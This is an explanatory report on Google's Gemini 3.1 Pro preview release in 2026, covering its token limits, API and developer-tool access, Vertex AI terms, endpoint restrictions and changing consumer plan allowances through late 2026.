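# Gemini 3.1 Pro: rollout, preview access and pricing

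## What did Google release on 19 February 2026?

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, on 19 February 2026. Gemini is the name of both a family of Google AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. Within the family, "Pro" models are for difficult work, and "Flash" models are faster and cheaper. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three months earlier. Google offered the new model to programmers, companies and users of its consumer apps on the same day, but only as a preview, which meant Google could change or withdraw it at short notice.

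### What the model takes in and gives back

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model, which means it generates intermediate reasoning before its answer. It accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files but returns only text, including code that can draw graphics on a screen. Users who want an image or a spoken reply need a different Gemini model.

Google measures a model's input and output in tokens, the small units into which it splits text, images, audio and video before the model processes them. It bills by the number of tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a text token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words.

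*Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, the model's page in Google's developer documentation, lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens, which Google often rounds to 1M and 64K. The input limit is the model's context window, the most material it can take at once. By Google's rule of thumb, the limits are roughly 630,000 to 840,000 words of input, or several long novels, and 39,000 to 52,000 words of output.

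Recordings and pictures use up the context window quickly. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the equivalent page for business customers, lists a maximum of about 8.4 hours of audio or about 45 minutes of video with sound per prompt. It also lists a maximum of 3,000 images, but each image takes 1,120 tokens at the default resolution, so about 936 images fill the window.

The model also uses a full context window less well than a partly filled one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card describing the model and its test results, reports scores on MRCR v2, a test of retrieving particular items from a long text, of 84.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million. The size of the drop is only approximate because the first figure is an average and the second is a measurement at a single length. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 77.0% and 26.3%, so the update improved the result at the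 shorter setting but not at one million tokens.

Thinking tokens are the working that a reasoning model generates before its answer. Developers can see their number separately from the answer's, but Google bills them as output. In *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*, a thread on Google's developer forum about an earlier model, someone replied that the price of a response covers both. Gemini 3 models adjust the amount of thinking to the prompt by default, but developers can also set a level. With 3.1 Pro, Google Cloud added a "medium" level, which lets developers trade some quality for speed or lower cost.

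Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training material ends. That is thirteen months before launch and the same cutoff that Google's *Gemini models* gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the previous generation. For anything more recent, Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on what the user supplies or on a search tool, which Google supports.

Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing new about how it made the model, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the architecture, training data and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) described a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the model's parameters are active for a given prompt.

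### From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1

Google began the Gemini 3 series with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, followed by a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Google's release notes for the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to send requests to the models, don't list Gemini 3 Pro as leaving preview before February. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was therefore replacing one preview model with another.

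The week before the launch, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses much more computation for hard problems in science and engineering. Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the new version was available to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, and to selected researchers, engineers and companies through the API. Google presented 3.1 Pro as the improved core model behind Deep Think's results, now available to many more people.

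The name leaked in the same week. On 11 February TestingCatalog News, an X account that follows unreleased AI products, posted that "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" had appeared on the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. King of Computer Media's *Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Could Be Imminent as Preview Version Spotted* (2026) reported the sighting the next day. Windows Report's *Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview Detected in Early Testing* traced the first mention to another X user, who had posted the name in the exact form that programs use. Google had not yet confirmed anything. On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) disclosed that Google DeepMind had given the firm access before release, which explained the sighting.

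Some business customers had also tried it early. *Introducing Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) quoted four companies that already had results. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reported an improvement of up to 15% over its best runs with Gemini 3 Pro, with fewer output tokens. Vendors choose which customers to quote at a launch, so this figure is probably at the favourable end of what early users saw.

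Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first Gemini update to raise the version number by .1, according to Li's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’* on the news site 9to5Google. In the previous two generations, the mid-cycle update was a .5. During the 2.5 generation, Google also kept one number through several revisions and told them apart by date. Its release notes list an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, a preview on 4 April, revised previews on 6 May and 5 June, and a stable version on 17 June. Google could have released 3.1 Pro in the same way, as a second dated preview of Gemini 3 Pro. VentureBeat read the choice of "3.1" as a sign that Google thought the gains large enough for a new number but did not want to oversell them as a new generation.

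### What Google announced, and for whom

The launch post, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, divided the release among developers, companies and consumers.

| Users | Product | What it is | Release stage on 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Gemini API, through Google AI Studio | Access for developers' own programs, with a website for trying the models | Preview |
| Developers | Gemini CLI | Gemini in a command-line window | Preview |
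| Developers | Google Antigravity | A platform for building software with AI agents | Preview |
| Developers | Android Studio | Google's tool for writing Android apps | Preview |
| Companies | Vertex AI | Google Cloud's platform for running AI models | Preview |
| Companies | Gemini Enterprise | Google's AI product for workplaces | Preview |
| Consumers | Gemini app | The chatbot | Rolling out, no separate stage named |
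| Consumers | NotebookLM | A research assistant that works from the user's own documents | Available, no separate stage named |

Google described the release of 3.1 Pro as a whole as a preview, which on a plain reading includes the Gemini app and NotebookLM, although it named no stage for either product individually. The opening list in its post applied the words "in preview" only to the developer tools. Further down, the post applied them to companies too, and Gerstenhaber did the same for Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise. The terms differed by product, and in NotebookLM only Pro and Ultra subscribers got the model.

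Google led with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark consists of visual puzzles in which a model has to infer the pattern behind a series of shapes and produce a new one that fits. Google called the result "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", which is a strong claim to base on one test. Scores on broader measures rose less. On the index in Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the new model has 156 points and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.

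Gemini 3.1 Pro was nonetheless among the strongest models available that day. Epoch AI ranked it third of the 161 models it was tracking at the time, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its own index, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It has since fallen to 38th of 240 in Epoch AI's ranking.

### Why a preview first

Google Cloud defines release stages for all its products, including AI models. A product in preview is ready for customers to test but may lack features. It comes with no commitment to technical support and no service level agreement (a contract clause promising a certain level of reliability). Google advises customers to use previews only in test environments unless it says otherwise. At general availability, or GA, Google opens a product to all customers, considers it ready for production use, and backs it with a service level agreement where one applies.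 On the Gemini API, Google usually calls a model at this stage "stable".

The preview stage is shown in the model ID, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, which is the exact name a program sends to choose the model. In the previous generation, the ID changed from `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05` to `gemini-2.5-pro` when the model became stable, so developers who start on a preview will probably have to change the ID in their code later. Google also released a second ID, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools`, for developers who let the model run shell commands alongside their own tools. This variant is better at picking the developer's tools, but Google warned that its quality may fluctuate on work that does not need them. Google's API release notes date the variant to launch day, while Google Cloud gives 23 February for business customers.

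Google said it was starting with a preview to "validate these updates" and to make further progress in areas such as "ambitious agentic workflows", in which a model carries out many steps itself and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. Google did not explain what would count as validation or how much the agentic work had to improve.

The second reason fits Google DeepMind's own test results, which were uneven on this kind of work and gave the company grounds for wanting more time. On APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks, 3.1 Pro scored 33.5%, against 18.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 29.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. That was the best result in the comparison, but 3.1 Pro still failed about two tasks in three. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on expert tasks using Elo scores, as in chess, Google DeepMind reported 1317 for 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had 1195, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 1462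 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had 1633.

The first reason is harder to pin down, but Google presumably still had to validate how the model behaved in ordinary use, with more people and more unusual requests than a laboratory can arrange. It evidently did not need the preview to test for severe risks, because Google DeepMind had completed that testing before the release. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could add seriously to the danger of, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. Google DeepMind reported a full evaluation across five areas of risk. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but stayed below the critical level in all five areas.

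Google wrote that general availability would come "soon" but gave no date, as Android Authority's *Gemini 3.1 Pro is here with better reasoning and problem-solving* (2026) pointed out the same day. Developers could make a rough estimate in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from its first preview to a stable version in 74 days, which would have put a stable 3.1 Pro in early May 2026. Google Cloud previews of all kinds last about six months on average, which would have put it in the second half of August. Both dates passed, and on 26 November Google Cloud still listed the model as a public preview.

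## How could developers and companies get access?

Developers could try Gemini 3.1 Pro for free in a web browser through Google AI Studio. To build the model into their own programs, they needed a paid account for either the Gemini API or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Google also offered the model in its coding tools, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Android Studio, which people could use with a subscription or, in some cases, a free account. These tools had usage quotas, and Google changed the terms of Gemini CLI and Antigravity within four months of the launch.

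### Gemini API and Google AI Studio

The Gemini API is for anyone who writes software, from students to large companies. A program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters that the developer gets from AI Studio. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, 3.1 Pro was free to try in AI Studio but had no free tier in the API. Two cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did have a free API tier. A developer who had built a prototype on either model's free tier therefore had to set up billing before switching to 3.1 Pro.

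Google limits requests per minute, requests per day and tokens per minute. Google's *Rate limits* specifies that the limits apply to each project rather than each API key, so creating more keys doesn't raise them. The daily count resets at midnight Pacific time. Preview models such as 3.1 Pro have tighter limits than stable ones. For some accounts, Google also limits spending over any ten-minute period, depending on billing history and usage tier.

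Daily request limits are harder to find. In *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*, a September 2026 post on Google's developer forum, M_IRFAN_RAMADHAN_PAS asked how many requests a day Tier 2 allowed, to decide whether upgrading would be enough for a business application. The answer was to compare the tiers on a page inside AI Studio, which developers had to sign in to see.

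### What happens in a request

A developer first chooses the model by putting its ID, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, in the address to which the program sends the request, and attaches the API key. The rest of a simple request is a short block of structured text:

```json
{
  "generationConfig": {"thinkingConfig": {"thinkingLevel": "medium"}},
  "contents": [{"parts": [{"text": "List every deadline in this contract: ..."}]}]
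}
```

The second line sets the thinking level, and the third contains the input.

The thinking level controls how deeply the model may reason before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts low, medium and high. Google recommends low for simple instructions and chat, and describes medium, the new level, as balanced for most tasks. The default is high, which is the slowest setting and usually the most expensive, because Google bills thinking tokens as output. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* describes a range from a quick response to several minutes of reasoning.

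Google treats the thinking levels as relative allowances, not fixed numbers of tokens, so developers can't use them to calculate the cost of a request in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lacks the "minimal" level, at which the Flash models do almost no thinking on most requests.

Google advises putting the question at the end when the input is long. It also advises leaving temperature, which controls how varied the output is, at its default of 1.0, because lower values can make the model loop or perform worse on hard problems. The program receives the answer as text once the model finishes reasoning.

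Some tasks take several exchanges because the model needs a tool. In function calling, the developer describes functions that the program can run, and the model replies with the name of a function and the values to give it. In one of Google's examples, a user wants to check a flight and book a taxi. The model sends a request to look up the flight, receives the result and then sends a request to book the taxi.

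At each of these steps the API also returns a "thought signature", an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, which the program has to send back unchanged. If a signature is missing during function calling, the API rejects the request. In ordinary chat it accepts the request, but the answers get worse. Developers who wrote their own code for handling conversations had to make sure it returned the signatures.

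Google lists the following tools and features for 3.1 Pro on the Gemini API:

| Tool or feature | What it does | Works with 3.1 Pro? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding with Google Search or Google Maps | Looks up current information | Yes |
| URL context | Reads web pages that the developer specifies | Yes |
| Code execution | Writes and runs code while answering | Yes |
| Function calling | Requests actions from the developer's program | Yes |
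| Structured outputs | Returns the answer in a format the developer defines | Yes |
| File Search | Searches documents the developer has uploaded | In AI Studio only |
| Live API | Holds a conversation in real time | No |
| Image generation | Produces pictures | No |
| Audio generation | Produces speech and other sound | No |

Developers can combine Google's built-in tools with their own functions in one request. The list doesn't include computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, although this is a feature of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash according to Google's developer guide. The API supports context caching, the cheaper Batch and Flex services, and the more expensive Priority service.

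### The customtools model ID

Google's developer guide recommends the second model ID, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools`, to developers who find that the standard model uses bash commands instead of their own tools. Coding agents often have access to both bash, a general command line, and tools that the developer wrote for particular jobs, such as `view_file` and `search_code`. The model can read a file either way.

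OpenRouter's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview Custom Tools* (2026) describes the variant as preventing overuse of bash when more efficient functions are available. Efficiency is probably only part of the appeal. A developer can write a file viewer that returns only the relevant lines or refuses to open certain folders, but the model bypasses these limits if it reads the file through bash.

The two IDs cost the same, but the variant has drawbacks besides the fluctuating quality that Google warned of. It doesn't support Provisioned Throughput, Vertex AI's option for reserving capacity in advance. By November 2026 it also had tighter limits on attachments, such as 1,000 pages per PDF instead of the standard model's 3,000. It therefore suits a coding agent much better than, say, a program that analyses long documents.

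Developers started using the variant almost immediately. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, added both IDs to his software for running language models on launch day. On 20 February sehoon38 (2026), a contributor to Gemini CLI, proposed making the tool use the variant, but only for people who signed in with an API key.

### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. People could sign in with a personal Google account, use an API key, or get access through their employer's licence for Gemini Code Assist, Google's assistant for programmers. A personal subscription did not always include 3.1 Pro. In *Bought "Google AI Plus" cannot use gemini3.1-pro on gemini cli*, a new subscriber to Google's cheapest paid plan complained that they couldn't use the model and posted a menu that offered Flash models.

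Google's *Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini CLI* describes how the tool limited use of the previous Pro model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the same system presumably applied to 3.1 Pro. By default, Gemini CLI sent simple prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and complex ones to the Pro model. To use the strongest model every time, a user had to select "Pro" with the `/model` command. Google also set a daily limit, which the document doesn't specify. A user who reached it could switch to Gemini 2.5 Pro, pay for a higher limit or wait for the next reset.

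Companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence for Gemini Code Assist had to take two more steps. An administrator first had to switch the company's release channel to "Preview" in Google Cloud, and each user then had to turn on preview features in Gemini CLI. A company's programmers therefore had no access to preview models unless its administrator made the switch.

In May 2026 Google announced that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI for personal accounts. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra on 18 June, four months after Gemini 3.1 Pro launched. Standard and Enterprise customers kept their access, and TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that business users didn't need to do anything. Google did not list API keys among the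 types of access that were ending.

According to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026), Gemini CLI was a product for the terminal, while Antigravity CLI is the terminal part of a larger platform. Google acknowledged that the replacement would not have all of Gemini CLI's features at first.

### Google Antigravity

That larger platform, Antigravity, combines a code editor, a screen for managing several AI agents and an agent that can operate a browser. Google offers a free plan and gives Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers higher limits. It measures use by the "work done" by the agent, as Google (2025) announced before 3.1 Pro came out. Hard tasks therefore use more of the quota than easy ones, which makes it difficult to predict how many requests a quota will cover.

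Google changed the quotas several times:

- **December 2025:** Pro and Ultra subscribers had quotas that refreshed every five hours. Free users had a weekly limit.
- **March 2026:** Pro subscribers still had the five-hour refresh, but only until they reached a weekly limit, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 12 March. Ultra subscribers had no weekly limit.
- **May 2026:** Google tripled the limits for Gemini models on all paid plans and reset everyone's weekly quota.
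- **October 2026:** Both Pro and Ultra had weekly limits, with the highest for Ultra, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity weekly quota cooldown explained*, which had checked Google's documentation on 30 October.

The weekly limit for Pro subscribers caused trouble for people who had chosen Antigravity to use 3.1 Pro. Sdfgh_Sdfgh, in *Antigravity thing Im a free user, but Im pro*, asked why a Pro subscriber was locked out of the model for a week when the maximum should have been five hours. A respondent on Google's forum explained that the Pro plan came with generous limits for Flash models but only a "baseline quota" for the most advanced ones, and recommended Ultra for developers who needed those models constantly.

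In *Quota Bug*, another Pro subscriber reported waiting five days for the quota to refresh, then being locked out for 165 hours (almost seven days) after sending one request. The subscriber suspected that Antigravity was miscounting, but the request may have started a long agent task, which would have used far more of the quota than a single question. The post also shows that Antigravity offered 3.1 Pro in "High" and "Low" versions, presumably its thinking levels.

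Individual complaints can't show how common such lockouts were, but there were enough for Google to respond. Android Authority linked the increase in May to a backlash over tighter limits on the Pro plan two days earlier. Subscribers who reached their limit could also continue on AI credits, a prepaid allowance Google had added to its plans. An API key was more predictable than a Pro subscription for anyone who needed 3.1 Pro every working day, because developers paid by usage and did not face a weekly lockout.

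### Android Studio

Android Studio includes an AI assistant for people who write Android apps. A month before 3.1 Pro came out, Mohan and Johns (2026) described the assistant's model options in *LLM flexibility, Agent Mode improvements, and new agentic experiences in Android Studio*. Developers could use a default Gemini model for free, or add a paid Gemini API key to choose among Google's latest models with a larger quota. They could also connect models from other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

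Android Developers' *Gemini 3 is now available for AI assistance in Android Studio* announced limited Gemini 3 access for free users, with a context window of one million tokens, and recommended an API key for longer sessions. Organisations with Gemini Code Assist Enterprise had to join a waiting list and have an administrator enable preview models. Google wrote these terms for Gemini 3 Pro. When it added 3.1 Pro to Android Studio in February, its launch post gave no separate terms or limits, so a paid API key was the surest way to get the new model.

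### Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise

Vertex AI is for companies that run AI models as part of their own systems on Google Cloud. A company uses it through a Google Cloud project, the account unit that holds its settings and bills, and must turn on billing to deploy Google's example app for 3.1 Pro. Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini Enterprise is a separate product.

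Most companies can start by paying for what they use. Google Cloud sorts these customers into usage tiers by spending over 30 days, and on 10 September 2026 it added a fourth tier for those spending more than $50,000. Companies that need steadier service can pay extra for Priority requests, which became generally available on 14 May, or reserve capacity through Provisioned Throughput. Google excludes the customtools variant from reserved capacity but lists no such exclusion for the standard model ID.

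While the model was in preview, Google also raised the limits on the files companies could send. In August 2026, it allowed one audio file per prompt and PDFs of up to 50 MB. By 26 November, it allowed 1,000 audio files per prompt, and PDFs of almost 2 GB if the customer kept them in Google's cloud storage. The limit on total audio length stayed the same, so the higher file limit helped customers with many short recordings but not those with longer ones.

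Some companies used 3.1 Pro on the platform through agents instead of building on it directly. Google's Deep Research Agent, which plans and carries out research on the web and in a company's data, ran on the model when Google announced the agent in April. CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes security flaws in software, offered 3.1 Pro as an alternative to its default model in August.

Gemini Enterprise is for employees who want to use AI at work without programming. PYMNTS's *Google Expands Gemini 3.1 Pro Across Cloud and Enterprise Platforms* described it as a product for corporate data and workflows. Employees get access through their employer's subscription and don't need an API key. Gerstenhaber gave no usage limits for 3.1 Pro there.

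### The global endpoint

An endpoint is the address to which a program sends its requests. Google Cloud has endpoints for individual regions, for larger areas such as the United States or the European Union, and for the whole world. Google listed only the global endpoint for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in August and on 26 November 2026, so companies using the model could not choose where Google would process their requests.

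This is a serious obstacle for organizations that must keep their data in one country, such as some hospitals, banks and public bodies. Storing the original files there doesn't help, because each request still sends their contents to the global endpoint. These organizations would have to remove the restricted data from their requests or use another model that Google offers in a suitable location. The Gemini API doesn't avoid the problem either, since Google's sample request goes to a single address that doesn't specify a location.

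On 9 September 2026, Google Cloud gave customers more control over location for some other services by accepting Priority requests at its US and EU endpoints as well as the global one. It did not add 3.1 Pro to the US or EU endpoint. An EU endpoint would only help companies that must keep data within the European Union, so a German company that must keep its data in Germany still couldn't use it.

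### Choosing between the Gemini API and Vertex AI

For an individual or a small team, the Gemini API was the simpler choice. A developer could test prompts for free in AI Studio, then add billing and call the same model from code with a single API key. The API also offered File Search, which Google lists for AI Studio only.

Vertex AI made more sense for a company that already kept its data and billing on Google Cloud, or that expected heavy traffic and wanted to reserve capacity. It also offered models from Anthropic, xAI and other companies, which made it easier to switch if Google withdrew the preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a preview on both services, under the same model ID, so Vertex AI did not offer a more finished version.

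Moving a program between the two services could still require changes. For example, Google's developer guide says the API will return an error if a request asks a Gemini 3 model for more than one answer. On Vertex AI, Google lists a range of one to eight answers per request for 3.1 Pro.

Developers could also reach the model through other companies. Vercel's *Gemini 3.1 Pro is live on AI Gateway* announced the model's availability on a service that gives programs access to many AI models through one connection. Vercel handles the credentials, so its customers don't need their own Google API account. OpenRouter, which provides a similar service, listed the customtools variant from 25 February at Google's basic rates of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. These services suit developers who want to compare or combine models from several companies, but they also mean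 that another company handles the data.

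## Who could use it in the Gemini app and NotebookLM?

At launch, everyone could use Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gemini app, including free users. Subscribers could send it more prompts, and only those on Google's two most expensive plans could use it in NotebookLM. In May 2026, Google replaced daily prompt limits with an allowance based on computing power. In October, it announced that free users would lose access to the model on 9 October, and subscribers to the cheapest plan later learned that they would lose it on 13 November.

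### Plans and prices at launch

In April 2026, the model menu in the Gemini app offered Fast for everyday tasks, Thinking for a balance of speed and reasoning, and Pro for difficult mathematics and code. TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again* reported on launch day that Google had updated the Pro option to 3.1 Pro on every plan, from free to Ultra. Some people who already used Pro disliked the change and complained that 3.1 Pro had less personality and empathy.

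The terms for personal accounts in the months after launch were as follows:

| Plan | US price per month | 3.1 Pro prompts per day | Context window in the app | 3.1 Pro in NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | "Basic access", no fixed number | 32,000 tokens | No |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | Up to 30 | 128,000 tokens | No |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Up to 100 | 1 million tokens | Yes |
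| Google AI Ultra | $249.99 | Up to 500 | 1 million tokens | Yes |

The prompt limits and context windows come from Google's support page as of April. They were probably the same in February, because 9to5Google reported identical limits for Plus and Pro subscribers shortly before the launch, when the model was still Gemini 3 Pro. That report also gave the price of AI Pro. The prices of the other two paid plans come from Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (March 2026). New Ultra subscribers paid half price, $124.99, for the first three months.

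Ultra was poor value for someone who only wanted 3.1 Pro, because it cost over 12 times as much as AI Pro but allowed five times as many prompts. Ultra also included Deep Think, which subscribers could use up to ten times a day.

Plans differed in context window as well as in number of prompts. Free users had the same model as everyone else but only about 3% of its full window, enough for roughly 50 pages of text. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could give it up to 1,500 pages. Google warned that answers may not take all of the content into account when uploaded files exceed the window.

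### How the daily limits worked

The numbers in the table were maximums. Google said that long prompts, large files and long conversations would reduce how many prompts a user could send. It also spread the limits over the day, so an AI Pro subscriber could not count on sending 100 prompts in one sitting. Using tools inside the app, such as Canvas and Gems, counted toward the limit for the model the user had selected.

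"Basic access" for free users was even vaguer. Google had introduced the term for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to PhoneArena, free users initially got five prompts a day, but high demand led Google to switch to a limit that varied with server load. PhoneArena's tester reached the new limit after three prompts. Google used the same term for 3.1 Pro, so free users could probably try the model on a few questions but not rely on it for a day's work.

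The app notified users when they were close to a limit and again when they reached it, with the time it would refresh. They could then continue the same conversation with the Fast model, wait, or upgrade to a more expensive plan. Google reserved the right to change the limits without notice. If it ran short of capacity, it might first restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan, including AI Plus subscribers.

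### NotebookLM

At launch, Google offered 3.1 Pro in NotebookLM only to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, without the small free allowance it offered in the Gemini app. It did not announce a separate prompt limit for the model there. Zenken's guide lists 500 notebooks with 300 sources each as part of the AI Pro plan, but those figures apply to NotebookLM as a whole.

In September, Google began to base usage limits in Gemini Notebook (apparently the new name for NotebookLM) on computing power. *Gemini Notebook switching to compute-based usage limits, like Gemini app* (Li, 2026) described this as the same kind of change Google had made to the Gemini app four months earlier.

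### The usage allowance introduced in May

In May 2026, Google stopped counting prompts in the Gemini app and started measuring how much computing power each user used. Google's support page gave the starting date as 17 May, but an email to AI Pro subscribers, which one of them posted in *Usage limits in gemini ai pro* on Google's developer forum, gave it as 20 May. The new system applied only to adults.

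Each prompt now used up part of an allowance. The amount depended on the prompt's complexity, the features used and the conversation's length. The allowance refreshed every five hours until the user reached a weekly limit, much as in Antigravity. Google warned that the Pro model, extended thinking, research reports, images, music and video would use up the allowance faster. They all drew on the same allowance, so a subscriber who made a video had less left for 3.1 Pro.

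Google expressed the limits for each plan as multiples:

- **Free:** the standard allowance.
- **AI Plus:** twice the standard allowance.
- **AI Pro:** four times the standard allowance.
- **AI Ultra:** five or 20 times the AI Pro allowance, depending on the version of the plan.

Google did not say how many prompts the standard allowance would cover, so subscribers could not tell whether they had gained or lost. But AI Pro became less generous relative to AI Plus, going from more than three times as many 3.1 Pro prompts to twice the allowance.

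Ultra became better value. According to Android Central's *The Google AI Pro plan just got a quiet downgrade*, Google introduced a $100 version of Ultra at its developer conference that month and cut the price of the top version from $250 to $200. If the larger allowance came with the $200 version, its subscribers paid ten times the price of AI Pro for 20 times the usage.

### Complaints and concessions

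On 21 May, 9to5Google (2026) reported complaints that a single prompt could use a few percent of the five-hour allowance under the new system. At 3% per prompt, for example, about 33 prompts would exhaust it. The complaints were about Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lighter model, and Google had warned that Pro would use more.

Even paying subscribers could not always get 3.1 Pro. Ludditus' *Some changes in Gemini AI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes an AI Pro subscriber who selected 3.1 Pro for the first message of the day and got an answer from Flash instead. The app attributed the switch to high demand for Pro. The post doesn't show how often this happened.

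Later in May, Google capped how much of the allowance one prompt could use so that people could get more out of the Pro model, according to heise's *Google loosens usage limits for Gemini models after user feedback*. Google also confirmed that failed requests would not count and promised a more detailed breakdown of usage, since the existing page gave only a general overview.

Prompts to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the lightest model in the app, stopped counting toward the usage allowance. According to 9to5Google, Google also made the app keep the user's chosen model between sessions, unless the user reached a cap and the app automatically switched to a lighter model. By August, Google was telling subscribers that they could continue their chats with Flash-Lite after reaching their limit. An AI Pro subscriber who ran out could keep working, but with a much weaker model than 3.1 Pro.

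### The October restriction

At the start of October, Google updated its support page to restrict which models people on the free and AI Plus plans could use. Li (2026) reported the change on 3 October in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*. A day later, TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI* gave the effective date as 9 October.

Free users were to lose both 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, leaving them with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) listed the remaining model as 3.1 Flash-Lite in its summary but 3.5 Flash-Lite in the article itself. TechRadar also listed 3.5, so that is probably correct.

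AI Plus, which by then cost $4.99 a month, was to lose 3.1 Pro but keep 3.6 Flash. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers kept their access, and AI Pro gained Deep Think. Google also planned to let users choose low, medium or high effort for a model. Higher effort would use up their allowance faster.

AI Plus subscribers kept access to the Pro models for five more weeks. In mid-October, Google emailed to tell them they would lose these models on 13 November, both in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search. Romero (2026) reported the emails on 14 October in *Gemini AI Plus subscribers will lose access to Pro models next month*. Subscribers could keep their old conversations with a Pro model but would have to use a different model to continue them.

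Sharma (2026) pointed out in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* that AI Plus subscribers had to move to AI Pro to keep using Pro models. AI Pro cost $19.99 a month, four times the price of AI Plus. Ultra started at $99.99.

Neither Mehta nor Sharma reported a reason from Google for the restriction, and Sharma noted that the email did not explain the later date either. A shortage of computing capacity is a plausible reason, because Google had already warned that it might restrict these users first when demand was high. Google may also have wanted more people to pay for AI Pro.

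### After Gemini 4 arrived

On 13 October, Google made Gemini 4 Argon available in the app to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to its announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro* (Li, 2026) confirmed that both plans included it. Until then, 3.1 Pro had powered the app's Pro option for almost eight months. AI Plus subscribers were still due to lose 3.1 Pro when Google's newer models reached the app.

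Not everyone with AI Pro got Argon in every product at once. Fraga (2026) reported in *Google recua após críticas e libera Gemini Argon para usuários de testes* that Google let some people with promotional AI Pro access use the model in Antigravity only after criticism.

Two more models followed in November. On 10 November, Google began offering Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for long and difficult projects, to Ultra subscribers. In *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, Keverenge (2026) found no date for its release on cheaper plans and noted that Google still recommended Argon for most coding and office work. On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Aubard (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Neon* that it had begun to appear in the app's menu for both AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

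AI Pro subscribers therefore had at least Argon and Neon by late November, but it is unclear whether they could still select 3.1 Pro. Google had replaced Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro in the menu in February, and it may have replaced 3.1 Pro with Argon in the same way. The menu offered several Gemini 4 models by November, though, so Google could have kept 3.1 Pro alongside them.

The table below shows who could use 3.1 Pro at three points in the year, with monthly US prices. The February column uses the prices and limits from March and April, and the October column uses the allowances Google set in May.

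| Plan | February 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Gemini app | Yes, with a limit that varied | No | No, if the October restriction still applied |
| AI Plus, Gemini app | Yes, up to 30 prompts a day ($7.99) | Yes, with twice the standard allowance ($4.99) | No, if Google went ahead on 13 November; price not established |
| AI Pro, Gemini app | Yes, up to 100 prompts a day ($19.99) | Yes, with four times the standard allowance ($19.99) | Not established; price not established |
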